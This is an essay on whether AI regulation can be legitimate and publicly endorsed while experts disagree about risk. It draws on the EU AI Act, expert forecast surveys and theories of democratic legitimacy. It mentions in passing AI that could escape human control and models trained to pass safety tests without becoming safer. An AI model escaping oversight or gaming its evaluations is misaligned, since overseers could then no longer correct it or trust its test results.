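# Can AI Regulation Be Legitimate and Publicly Endorsed Without Expert Consensus?

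## What the question asks, and four tests for an answer

AI regulation means the laws and official rules that govern how companies and public bodies build, release and use artificial intelligence. In late 2026, much of the argument about it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Specialists disagree about how dangerous these models are and how dangerous their successors will be. Some expect AI that could escape human control and kill enormous numbers of people, possibly within a few years. Others think that is unlikely and worry more about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, or about rules that hold back a useful technology. The public is less divided, at least on whether there should be more or less regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66 percent of Americans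 wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less.

The question is whether a rule can have a rightful claim on people's obedience, and the public's support, while specialists still disagree about the danger. Expert consensus means broad agreement among the relevant specialists on a stated question, so neither one eminent researcher's advice nor a 60–40 split in a poll of researchers qualifies. Public endorsement means that most of the wider public accepts a specific rule after hearing its drawbacks and the alternatives. The Navigator figure is only a start by that standard, because it measures support for "more regulation" rather than for a specific rule with stated drawbacks.

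### Three readings of "without expert consensus"

"Without expert consensus" can mean that lawmakers need not wait until experts agree, that experts should not be the ones who decide, or that lawmakers can do without expert knowledge. People switch between these meanings when they argue, and this changes the answer. For example, a rule might forbid a company to release a frontier model until the model has passed a set of safety tests. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a vast majority of Americans favor making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks.

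If the claim is only that lawmakers need not wait for consensus, the testing rule is fairly easy to defend. Researchers who disagree about whether AI could end civilization may still agree on whether a particular model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen, and a test can measure that. Experts would still design the tests, run them and argue about the results. The open questions are how much experts can disagree before a rule becomes hard to defend, and how burdensome the rule may be while they disagree.

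The claim that experts should not decide is stronger. Suppose testers find that a new model doubles an untrained person's chance of making a dangerous pathogen, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and that the same model speeds up drug research. Specialists are the right people to produce and dispute those numbers, but more biology would not settle whether the drugs are worth the extra risk. In expert-led policymaking, specialists, regulators or standards bodies settle most of the content under a general mandate from elected politicians. In this case, the statute would require "adequate" safety and an agency would pick the threshold. Anyone who thinks experts should not decide wants legislators, voters or a panel of citizens to pick it, with experts advising.

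The public may not want to decide how AI is regulated. Navigator Research also found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. But a public that knowingly hands a decision to experts has still made a judgement, and it can take the decision back.

If "without expert consensus" means without any expert knowledge, the answer is no, though hardly anyone who favors public judgement means this. The testing rule would fail because nobody could work out what the tests should look for, or notice when a company had trained a model to pass them without making it safer. A flat ban on new releases needs less expertise, but someone would still have to define a new model and be able to tell when a company had broken the ban.

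The serious disagreements are about two separate questions, whether to wait for expert consensus and who should decide. A government can act before any consensus exists and leave all the details to an expert agency, or it can wait years for scientific agreement and then let parliament decide.

### What makes a rule legitimate

Legitimacy is the standing that gives people reason to accept a rule even when they would have chosen otherwise. The testing rule would need legitimacy with both a developer who thinks the tests waste six months and a citizen who thinks they are far too weak. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, a paper on how economic globalization affects national democracies, Scharpf (1998) likewise holds that an argument for legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against one's own preferences.

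Scharpf finds two sources of such a duty in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. With input legitimacy, people have reason to comply because the law expresses their own choices. With output legitimacy, they have reason to comply because government solves, in the common interest, problems that they could not solve alone or through markets. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a source between these two, called throughput, which concerns the process that turns demands into policy. Schmidt judges that process by its efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to organized groups of citizens.

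For the testing rule, input legitimacy depends on whether elected representatives chose to require tests. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the agency then published its drafts, gave reasons, and listened to anyone besides the companies. Output legitimacy depends on whether the tests catch dangerous models.

Scholars often assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that people forgive a remote central bank if prices stay stable. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, explain that throughput works differently. An excellent process cannot compensate for bad results or for shutting citizens out, but a bad process can discredit both the results and the participation. Schmidt and Wood add that throughput is indispensable where nobody can yet determine the results. AI risk is close to an extreme case of this. If a testing rule is in force for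 ten years and no catastrophe happens, the researchers who expected one will credit the rule, and those who did not will call it a waste. The regulator then cannot point to its record as an aviation authority can, so its legitimacy depends more on who decided and how.

A rule can also be legitimate when people don't see it that way, and people can see a rule as legitimate when it isn't. Philosophers distinguish a descriptive and a normative sense of legitimacy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it has to meet some standard of justification, whatever people believe. Here, "legitimacy" means the normative sense, and "perceived legitimacy" means the belief. A survey can measure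 only perceived legitimacy. An agency that industry had captured might keep wide public trust for years because nobody outside had looked closely, and people might hate a law that a parliament passed after long, open debate.

Good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy either. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses social media as a cautionary example. The platforms let far more people speak and organize, but they still faced a crisis of trust because the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded with an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company moderates speech, but not its power to do so. The same doubt applies to AI companies that write rules for their own models, however carefully they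 consult.

### Why popularity is not enough, and expertise is not enough

Majority support alone is not enough to make a law legitimate. Scharpf argues that majority rule gives the losing side a reason to obey only if the majority cares about the minority's welfare. Because majorities do not always do so, democracies limit their power with individual rights, independent courts and other checks. For example, a law that let police use AI face recognition only in immigrant neighborhoods might be popular but would still wrong the people who live there.

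The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls a group that loses every vote a persistent minority. The majority may sincerely try to treat this group well and still never act on the group's own idea of good treatment.

Majorities can also be wrong about the facts, and adding voters does not necessarily correct the error. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that, in a vote between two options of which one is correct, the majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, votes sincerely and judges independently of the others. With 1,001 such voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is wrong just as often. On a technical question about AI that few people have studied, it is hard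 to know whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong. They also do not judge independently, since many of them draw on the same headlines and films.

A fair vote is not enough to make a law legitimate either. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, a philosophical defense of democracy, observes that a coin flip is also fair, because it gives everyone the same influence, namely none. Nobody would accept laws made that way, so people must expect something more from a vote, and Estlund thinks it is some tendency to get things right. He compares voting to a jury trial. A verdict drawn from a hat would not bind the jailer, but a jury's verdict does, even when it is mistaken, partly because testimony, cross-examination and deliberation make mistakes less likely.

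Estlund argues that having better judgement does not by itself give someone the right to decide for others. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it still comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government in that way, so political authority needs another basis, which Estlund says must be one that a wide range of reasonable people could accept. A claim to superior knowledge often fails this condition even when it is true, because reasonable people dispute who has the knowledge.

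In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that someone who can accurately claim to know best seems to have a better title to rule than someone who can only claim to have more people on their side. This is a good reply for subjects such as aircraft engineering, where there are decades of flights to draw on and an outsider can check whose predictions came true. It is much less convincing for frontier AI, where the researchers who fear a catastrophe and those who dismiss it all believe they know best, and a legislator has no long record by which to choose between them.

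There is still a real case for expert leadership, which Ter-Minassian (2025) presents in *Democratizing AI Governance* alongside the case for public participation. Scientists establish facts by testing them, and voting on them adds nothing. Exaggerated fears and hopes distort what the public hears about AI, and the technology moves faster than democratic deliberation. Ter-Minassian's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments put epidemiological expertise ahead of public opinion in imposing lockdowns. The example supports expert leadership less than it seems to, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but deciding how much lost schooling that was worth was a choice between values, and in democracies elected governments had to answer for it. Ter-Minassian also argues that many decisions about AI depend on effects anyone can understand,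 such as those on privacy and work, and ultimately favors a mixture of expert and public judgement.

Expert bodies are weakest on accountability. Voters can remove a legislator who sets a safety threshold badly, but not the members of a standards committee, and most voters will never learn who sat on it.

### The four tests

Four ways of making rules recur in the debate about AI. Expert bodies, such as regulators, standards committees and scientific panels, apply specialist knowledge under powers that politicians have given them. Opinion surveys record how a sample of people answer set questions, usually within minutes and without preparation. Elections let the whole electorate vote for representatives, and ballot measures let it vote on a proposed law. Lay panels are groups of randomly chosen non-specialists who deliberate. The best known is the citizens' assembly, whose members learn about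 an issue, discuss it over several days and vote on recommendations.

The same four tests apply to all of them. Authority is largely about input, judgement about throughput, and workability about output. Endorsement is about what the public thinks of the result.

A rule passes the test of authority if the body that made it had the right to decide. How much authority a body needs depends on what happens to its conclusions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public processes by how much power they carry. At the lowest level, participants inform whoever holds power. At the next level, they produce a finished decision that takes effect unless the power-holder amends or vetoes it through a procedure set in advance. Above that, their decisions are binding. Two hundred residents would need a very clear mandate to make law, but no special mandate to advise a ministry.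 The right to decide also has limits, including basic rights.

National borders are a harder problem for this test. Scharpf noted that German interest rates could put people out of work in France, although French voters had no say in them. Similarly, an AI model that one country allows onto the market can reach users almost everywhere. In practice, the test has to apply within a single jurisdiction, so it does not solve this problem. A rule fails the test if its makers had no mandate from a constitution, a statute or an elected government, or if they exceeded it.

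The test of judgement is whether the people who decided weighed the options using a fair account of the evidence. When experts disagree, a fair account has to describe the disagreement, including roughly how many specialists hold each view and why. The decision-makers don't have to become specialists, any more than a juror has to become a pathologist. A rule fails this test if its makers heard only one camp or chose without learning the drawbacks of the alternatives.

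A rule passes the endorsement test if most of the wider public accepts it once they know its drawbacks and the alternatives, including people who would have preferred something different. It fails if most people reject it once they know these things. The approval of a parliament or lay panel isn't enough, because its members sat through hearings that the rest of the population did not. Support for "regulation" in general isn't evidence that people would accept a particular rule.

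Workability is the simplest of the four tests and the easiest to forget when discussing democracy. The decision has to be written as rules that companies can follow, and someone has to be able to check whether they did. A law that required every model to be "safe", with no way to measure safety and no inspector able to check it, would fail this test even if every voter had supported it.

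## How expert-led rules are made, and what AI experts disagree about

In expert-led policymaking, politicians write a broad aim into law and leave most of the work to others. Specialists assess the evidence, a committee turns the aim into detailed standards or a code, and a regulator applies these to companies. The fullest example in AI is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for welfare benefits. Companies that build these systems must reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level, which the Act does not define.

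### How the EU fills in the details

Much of that work falls to standards bodies. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk systems. A company that follows one of these "harmonised standards" gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume it has met the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough. Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, concludes that the standards, though voluntary, have regulatory force in practice.

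National standards bodies send experts to the committees that write the standards, and many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow them. Unver finds that industry and technical specialists usually dominate such committees, while civil society groups take part only as far as their resources allow. Consumer groups usually can't pay an engineer to attend several years of meetings, as large companies can. The work has also been slow, and several core standards were still unfinished in 2026.

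For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the EU used a separate code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which took less than a year and ended in July 2025. According to the Commission, more than 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, safety researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a legal presumption that they do. The Commission enforces the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the market.

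The code requires companies with the most capable models to assess four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Each company then defines its own risk tiers and justifies which ones it considers acceptable. Parliament thus left the decision about how much risk is acceptable to the drafters, who left it to the companies, subject to the Commission's review. In March 2025, several members of Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that a draft of the code made it optional to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy, a question they believed the legislature had already settled.

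### What experts agree on

The closest thing to a shared account of the evidence is a report that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also helped lead the drafting of the EU code, so the people who assess the evidence and those who write the rules overlap.

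The experts agree on much about present systems. AI models still invent facts and write faulty code, and no combination of current methods prevents all such failures, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But expert views vary widely on how likely AI is to escape human control. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's web page introducing it, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

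Experts can also agree on which risks to study without agreeing on how serious those risks are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities, and a researcher who thinks the risk is tiny could support that priority.

Experts also broadly agree about who should act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the 272 participants put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed much less about which danger matters most. When each participant picked three top concerns from 24 risks, only 26.8 percent included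 the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey on catastrophic risk. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents saw differently worded questions about the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad. The median estimate was 5 percent on most versions and 10 percent on one.

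Individual answers varied widely around these medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that on one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent. A gap like that appears when a minority gives very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

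Critics doubt that such answers are worth much. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that most respondents probably do not analyze the risk carefully. Another researcher, Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the survey attracted people who were keen to be heard. AI Impacts answers Mitchell well by pointing out that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists cannot be producing that figure. But if anything, this strengthens Dietterich's objection, because 5 percent may just be what people write when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

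A larger survey than AI Impacts', by researchers at University College London, let AI researchers describe their worries in their own words. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry, though the response rate was just 4 percent. Both surveys could be accurate despite seeming to conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

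More recent forecasts look even further apart, mainly because they define catastrophe differently. Participants in the Delphi study estimated, on average, a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and a 12 percent chance if they took pragmatic ones. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina caused), or comparable damage to something like democracy.

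The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a much higher bar in its May and June 2026 survey round, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 with about 340 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. It compares these figures with the estimate of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25 percent.

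The panel's estimates also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow, but 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Experts who agree about how dangerous such systems would be can therefore give quite different overall estimates if they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

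Estimates of AI risk also vary with the kind of expert. In 2022 the institute held a tournament for 169 forecasters. About half were specialists in relevant fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and the superforecasters at 2.13 percent, as Hadshar and the institute report. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Those figures show how far apart informed people can be, but not how common either view is, because the organisers picked opponents.

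Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are no more settled. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116, although machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

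The panel answered a similar question in April and May 2026, about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation at a reasonable cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expected a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. That range of dates reflects how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one question in 2025 asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous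 math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent.

AI has also tended to improve faster than experts expected. In the April and May 2026 round, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, before the round had closed, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One forecast proves little, but Todd (2026) found a broader pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, superforecasters had underestimated it more, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These errors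 are a reason to discount the later dates, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe, since someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right that people will keep it under control.

### Facts, forecasts and values

A legislator who hears that "experts disagree" needs to know what kind of disagreement it is. Some disagreements concern facts about existing models, and tests can narrow these, at least if companies give outsiders access.

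Experts' disagreement about catastrophe is mostly about forecasts, and the evidence to settle it may come too late to be useful. No experiment in 2026 can establish whether people will be able to control AI systems that don't exist yet. Good forecasters can still do better than guessing, and shared definitions would remove some of the disagreement.

Experts would still disagree about values even if they all made the same forecast. Two specialists might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent, yet one may want to halt development while the other thinks the benefits justify the risk. Value judgments can also go unnoticed when they accompany a forecast. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. The 10 percent is the experts' estimate, but the people who wrote the frameworks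 decided how much risk is tolerable.

### Where experts and the public part ways

It matters more that specialists make these value judgements because their hopes and fears differ from the public's. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center (2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 US-based experts who had written or presented work for AI conferences. It found that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 percent and 23 percent.

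The experts and the public had similar views on regulation. Among the experts, 56 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 28 percent that it would go too far. The public's figures were 58 and 21 percent. Pew collected these answers in 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. They do not fit the common picture of a frightened public that wants rules and confident experts who resist them. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar finding from 2021, with 425 students in a computing master's program as the experts. The students supported the use of AI more than the public did, but they did not show greater support for regulating it.

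O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also point to research on other technologies, where specialists tend to tolerate the risks of their own field. If only specialists make policy, the people who see the most risk may have the least influence. But experts rate some AI risks higher than the public does. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave 35 percent. A rule written only by experts might therefore be stricter on accidents than people expect and looser on jobs than they would like.

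### The case for expert rule, and Dahl's reply

The argument for letting experts decide rests on complexity, speed and secrecy. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Few legislators could judge whether that threshold is right, and better training methods may soon make it outdated. Governments may also have to act quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Such an order needs no vote in Congress. Secrecy matters because publishing the full results of testing an AI model for bioweapons risks could help people who want to make such weapons.

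These are good reasons for legislators to delegate technical work, but each has limits. Expert committees can be slower than parliaments, as the EU standards show. And selected legislators, not only specialists, can examine secret evidence in closed sessions.

The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a harder case in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Nuclear strategy was highly technical and largely secret, and a president might have only minutes to decide. Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato. To deserve their power, guardians would need technical knowledge, a sound understanding of what is good for people, and enough virtue to pursue it. A weapons specialist's training supplies only the technical knowledge. For example, whether to destroy an enemy's cities after deterrence has failed is a moral question, and studying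 missiles gives a specialist no authority to settle it.

Dahl's argument goes further than Estlund's point that being right does not make someone the boss. Estlund was willing to suppose that the expert's judgement is better, but Dahl denies this for the moral part of the question. Likewise, in decisions about AI, a biologist has no more insight than a nurse or a farmer into how much extra risk is worth taking for a new drug.

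Ordinary voters have no special moral knowledge either, as a defender of expert rule can point out. But if nobody has a superior claim on the moral question, there is no reason to give a small group the final say on it. Dahl's argument still allows plenty of delegation, provided that elected representatives understand what they have delegated and can take it back.

### Dependence on companies, and politics inside the standards

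Delegation is riskier when the experts depend on the industry. AI companies have the most capable models, the records of how they trained them and the results of internal tests. They also employ many of the people who could interpret this information. Government testing bodies can provide some independent evidence, but often only about models that a company agrees to share.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Even without bribery, an agency that gets its information, its staff and its sense of what is feasible from a few companies may start to see problems as they do. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

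In the opinion piece *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) accuses the EU of letting industry groups such as DigitalEurope shape the AI Act while ordinary citizens had little access. The piece supports the charge of unequal access better than the charge of industry capture, because it does not trace particular clauses to particular lobbyists. The Act also places many duties on the industry, which counts against the charge of capture. The Delphi study gives a more general reason for concern. Its participants held developers highly responsible for preventing harm, but a developer that slows down to be careful loses ground to its competitors.

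Critics also complain that technical standards conceal political choices. Alrawi describes how the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The system used nationality as a variable and wrongly flagged many families. Franciska Manuputty, a single mother, had to repay 30,000 euros and came to rely on food banks.

A standard for such systems might require them to be "fair", but definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimants in one group commit fraud, and 50 of 1,000 in another. A system catches 80 percent of the fraudsters in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are guilty. It treats the groups equally by those two measures, but it wrongly accuses 80 of the 900 honest people in the first group, or 8.9 percent, and 40 of the 950 in the second, or 4.2 percent. Unless the system becomes perfect, equalising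 those rates means giving up equality on at least one of the other measures. A committee that picks one measure is therefore deciding who will be harmed by the system's mistakes, which is not a purely technical question.

Unver argues that this happens throughout the EU process, and that calling such choices technical depoliticises them. Defenders can answer that an elected parliament set the aims and that standards are voluntary. EU law also lets member states and Parliament object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. Somebody has to choose a measure of fairness, and without a standard each company would choose its own and the public would learn even less about the choice.

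The last of these answers is the strongest. It is a good reason to have standards, but not to leave the value choices to the committee. Specialists could work out how each measure of fairness would affect each group and send the options to Parliament or the Commission, which would choose between them in public. This would take longer, and politicians might dislike having to choose. The other safeguards can work, but only if someone notices a political choice in a long technical document.

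### How the expert route does on the four tests

Expert-led policymaking is best at producing workable rules. Specialists know what a test can measure, and companies that help draft the rules can point out any that nobody could follow. The EU's record on workability is still mixed, because standards that companies are meant to follow don't exist yet.

It can also pass the test of authority, because elected bodies adopted the AI Act, and the Act defines roles for the Commission and the standards bodies. The mandate is weakest where the law uses words like "acceptable", because Parliament never chose between the levels of risk that the word could cover. The drafters of a code exceed their mandate if they narrow what the legislature agreed, as the members who protested in 2025 believed they had.

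On judgement, the results vary across the process. The *International AI Safety Report* openly describes expert disagreement but does not weigh policy options. The standards committees do, but they include too few of the people who will live with the consequences and have no systematic account of how many specialists hold each view. To pass, a committee would have to publish the trade-offs it faced and why it resolved them as it did.

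Expert-led rule-making involves little effort to win public endorsement. Many people trust independent experts, which suggests they would accept delegating some decisions to them, but doesn't show that they accept a particular limit on risk and its costs. Most will never hear that a committee has set such a limit, and they often have to pay to read the standard that contains it.

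## When a rule can be justified although experts disagree

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) compared an inspector checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with one checking that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. No amount of testing makes either conclusion certain, so each inspector has to decide when to stop. The drug inspector should demand much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill people. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not wanted to be surer.

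Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument around 2000, found that this risk arises well before researchers reach their final conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin gives rats cancer, pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver slides showed tumors. The more of these slides they counted as tumors, the more dangerous dioxin looked. People who test AI models face the same kind of choice when a model gives a half-useful answer to a question about pathogens.

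One reply to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. He answered that "the probability is p" is itself a hypothesis, which a scientist has to accept on imperfect evidence. This is weaker than his main argument, since a scientist can give a range or explain how uncertain the figure is. But whoever is right, someone has to make a value judgement about how much risk is too much. Legislators make it if scientists only report probabilities, and otherwise scientists make it on everyone's behalf. So anyone who says that the evidence on AI isn't strong enough yet is partly making a claim about values, and Dahl's argument against guardianship applies to that part.

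### A threshold for acting

A little algebra shows how much agreement a rule needs. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, so that the expected loss is pL. A safeguard costs C, including any benefits it delays, and removes a share r of the risk. With the safeguard in place, the expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. That is less than pL if prL is greater than C, so the safeguard is worth having when

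p > C / (rL)

Suppose, for illustration, that a testing rule for frontier models costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Then rL is $10 trillion, and the threshold is $20 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.2 percent.

An expert who puts the risk at 0.5 percent expects the rule to prevent $50 billion in losses. One who puts it at 5 percent expects the rule to prevent $500 billion, and one who puts it at 20 percent expects $2 trillion. All three should favor the rule, even though the highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. An expert who puts the risk at 0.01 percent expects the rule to prevent only $1 billion and should oppose it.

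So experts can disagree widely about the risk and still agree about the rule, if their estimates are all on the same side of the 0.2 percent threshold. Two experts who put the risk at 0.1 and 0.3 percent nearly agree about it, but the first should oppose this rule and the second should support it. Most of the expert estimates in the previous section are above the threshold, though the sceptics' 0.12 percent estimate for an existential catastrophe is below it.

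The threshold also depends on how much risk the rule removes. If the tests remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 2 percent, and the expert who puts the risk at 0.5 percent should no longer support the rule.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the rule reduces the risk, and some experts deny this. A testing rule in one country might slow its careful companies while a careless rival abroad takes the lead. A pause might delay safety research that needs stronger models to study. In either case r could be negative, and then no value of p would justify the rule, and a higher p would make it worse. If the rule increases the risk by 2 percent of its current size, an expert who puts that risk at 20 percent should expect the rule to add $400 billion in losses. Two people who think a catastrophe is equally likely can therefore disagree about a pause,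 and a survey that measures only how likely they think it is will not show why.

A second problem is that L may not be a sum of money. US agencies value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million for each of eight billion people, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, without counting anyone not yet born. The threshold for the testing rule would then fall to one in 400,000, and even the expert at 0.01 percent should support it. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent a very unlikely disaster. Some people would refuse to put a price on extinction at all, and AI researchers have no special qualification for choosing L.

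Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that AI-caused extinction is too unlike any past event for anyone to estimate its probability. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that forecasters can split the risk into parts and multiply their probabilities. The parts are whether anyone builds AI more capable than people, whether its goals conflict with human interests, and whether the conflict ends in extinction. Past breakthroughs, misbehaving AI systems and the species that humans have wiped out offer some evidence about these parts.

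Tokson is right that such estimates need not be arbitrary, but they can still vary widely. If the three parts are 50, 20 and 10 percent, the risk is 1 percent. If they are 80, 50 and 50 percent, it is 20 percent, and it would be hard to prove either set wrong. The difference matters a lot for an expensive rule, but it may not matter for a cheap one, because both results are far above 0.2 percent.

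Finally, experts may agree that a rule is needed but disagree about what it should require. A test that measures the wrong thing costs as much as a good one but removes little or none of the risk. The AI Act's computing threshold has the same problem, since better training methods may make it outdated. Lawmakers can act without consensus on p, but they need enough technical agreement to believe that r is well above zero.

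### Precaution, and the risks it creates

When nobody can calculate the odds, many governments turn to the precautionary principle, which started in environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists went further in the Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

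*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four quite different versions of the principle, taken from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the weakest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The second adds a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires people who carry out a potentially dangerous activity to use the best available safety technology unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk. The fourth bans the activity until they have shown this.

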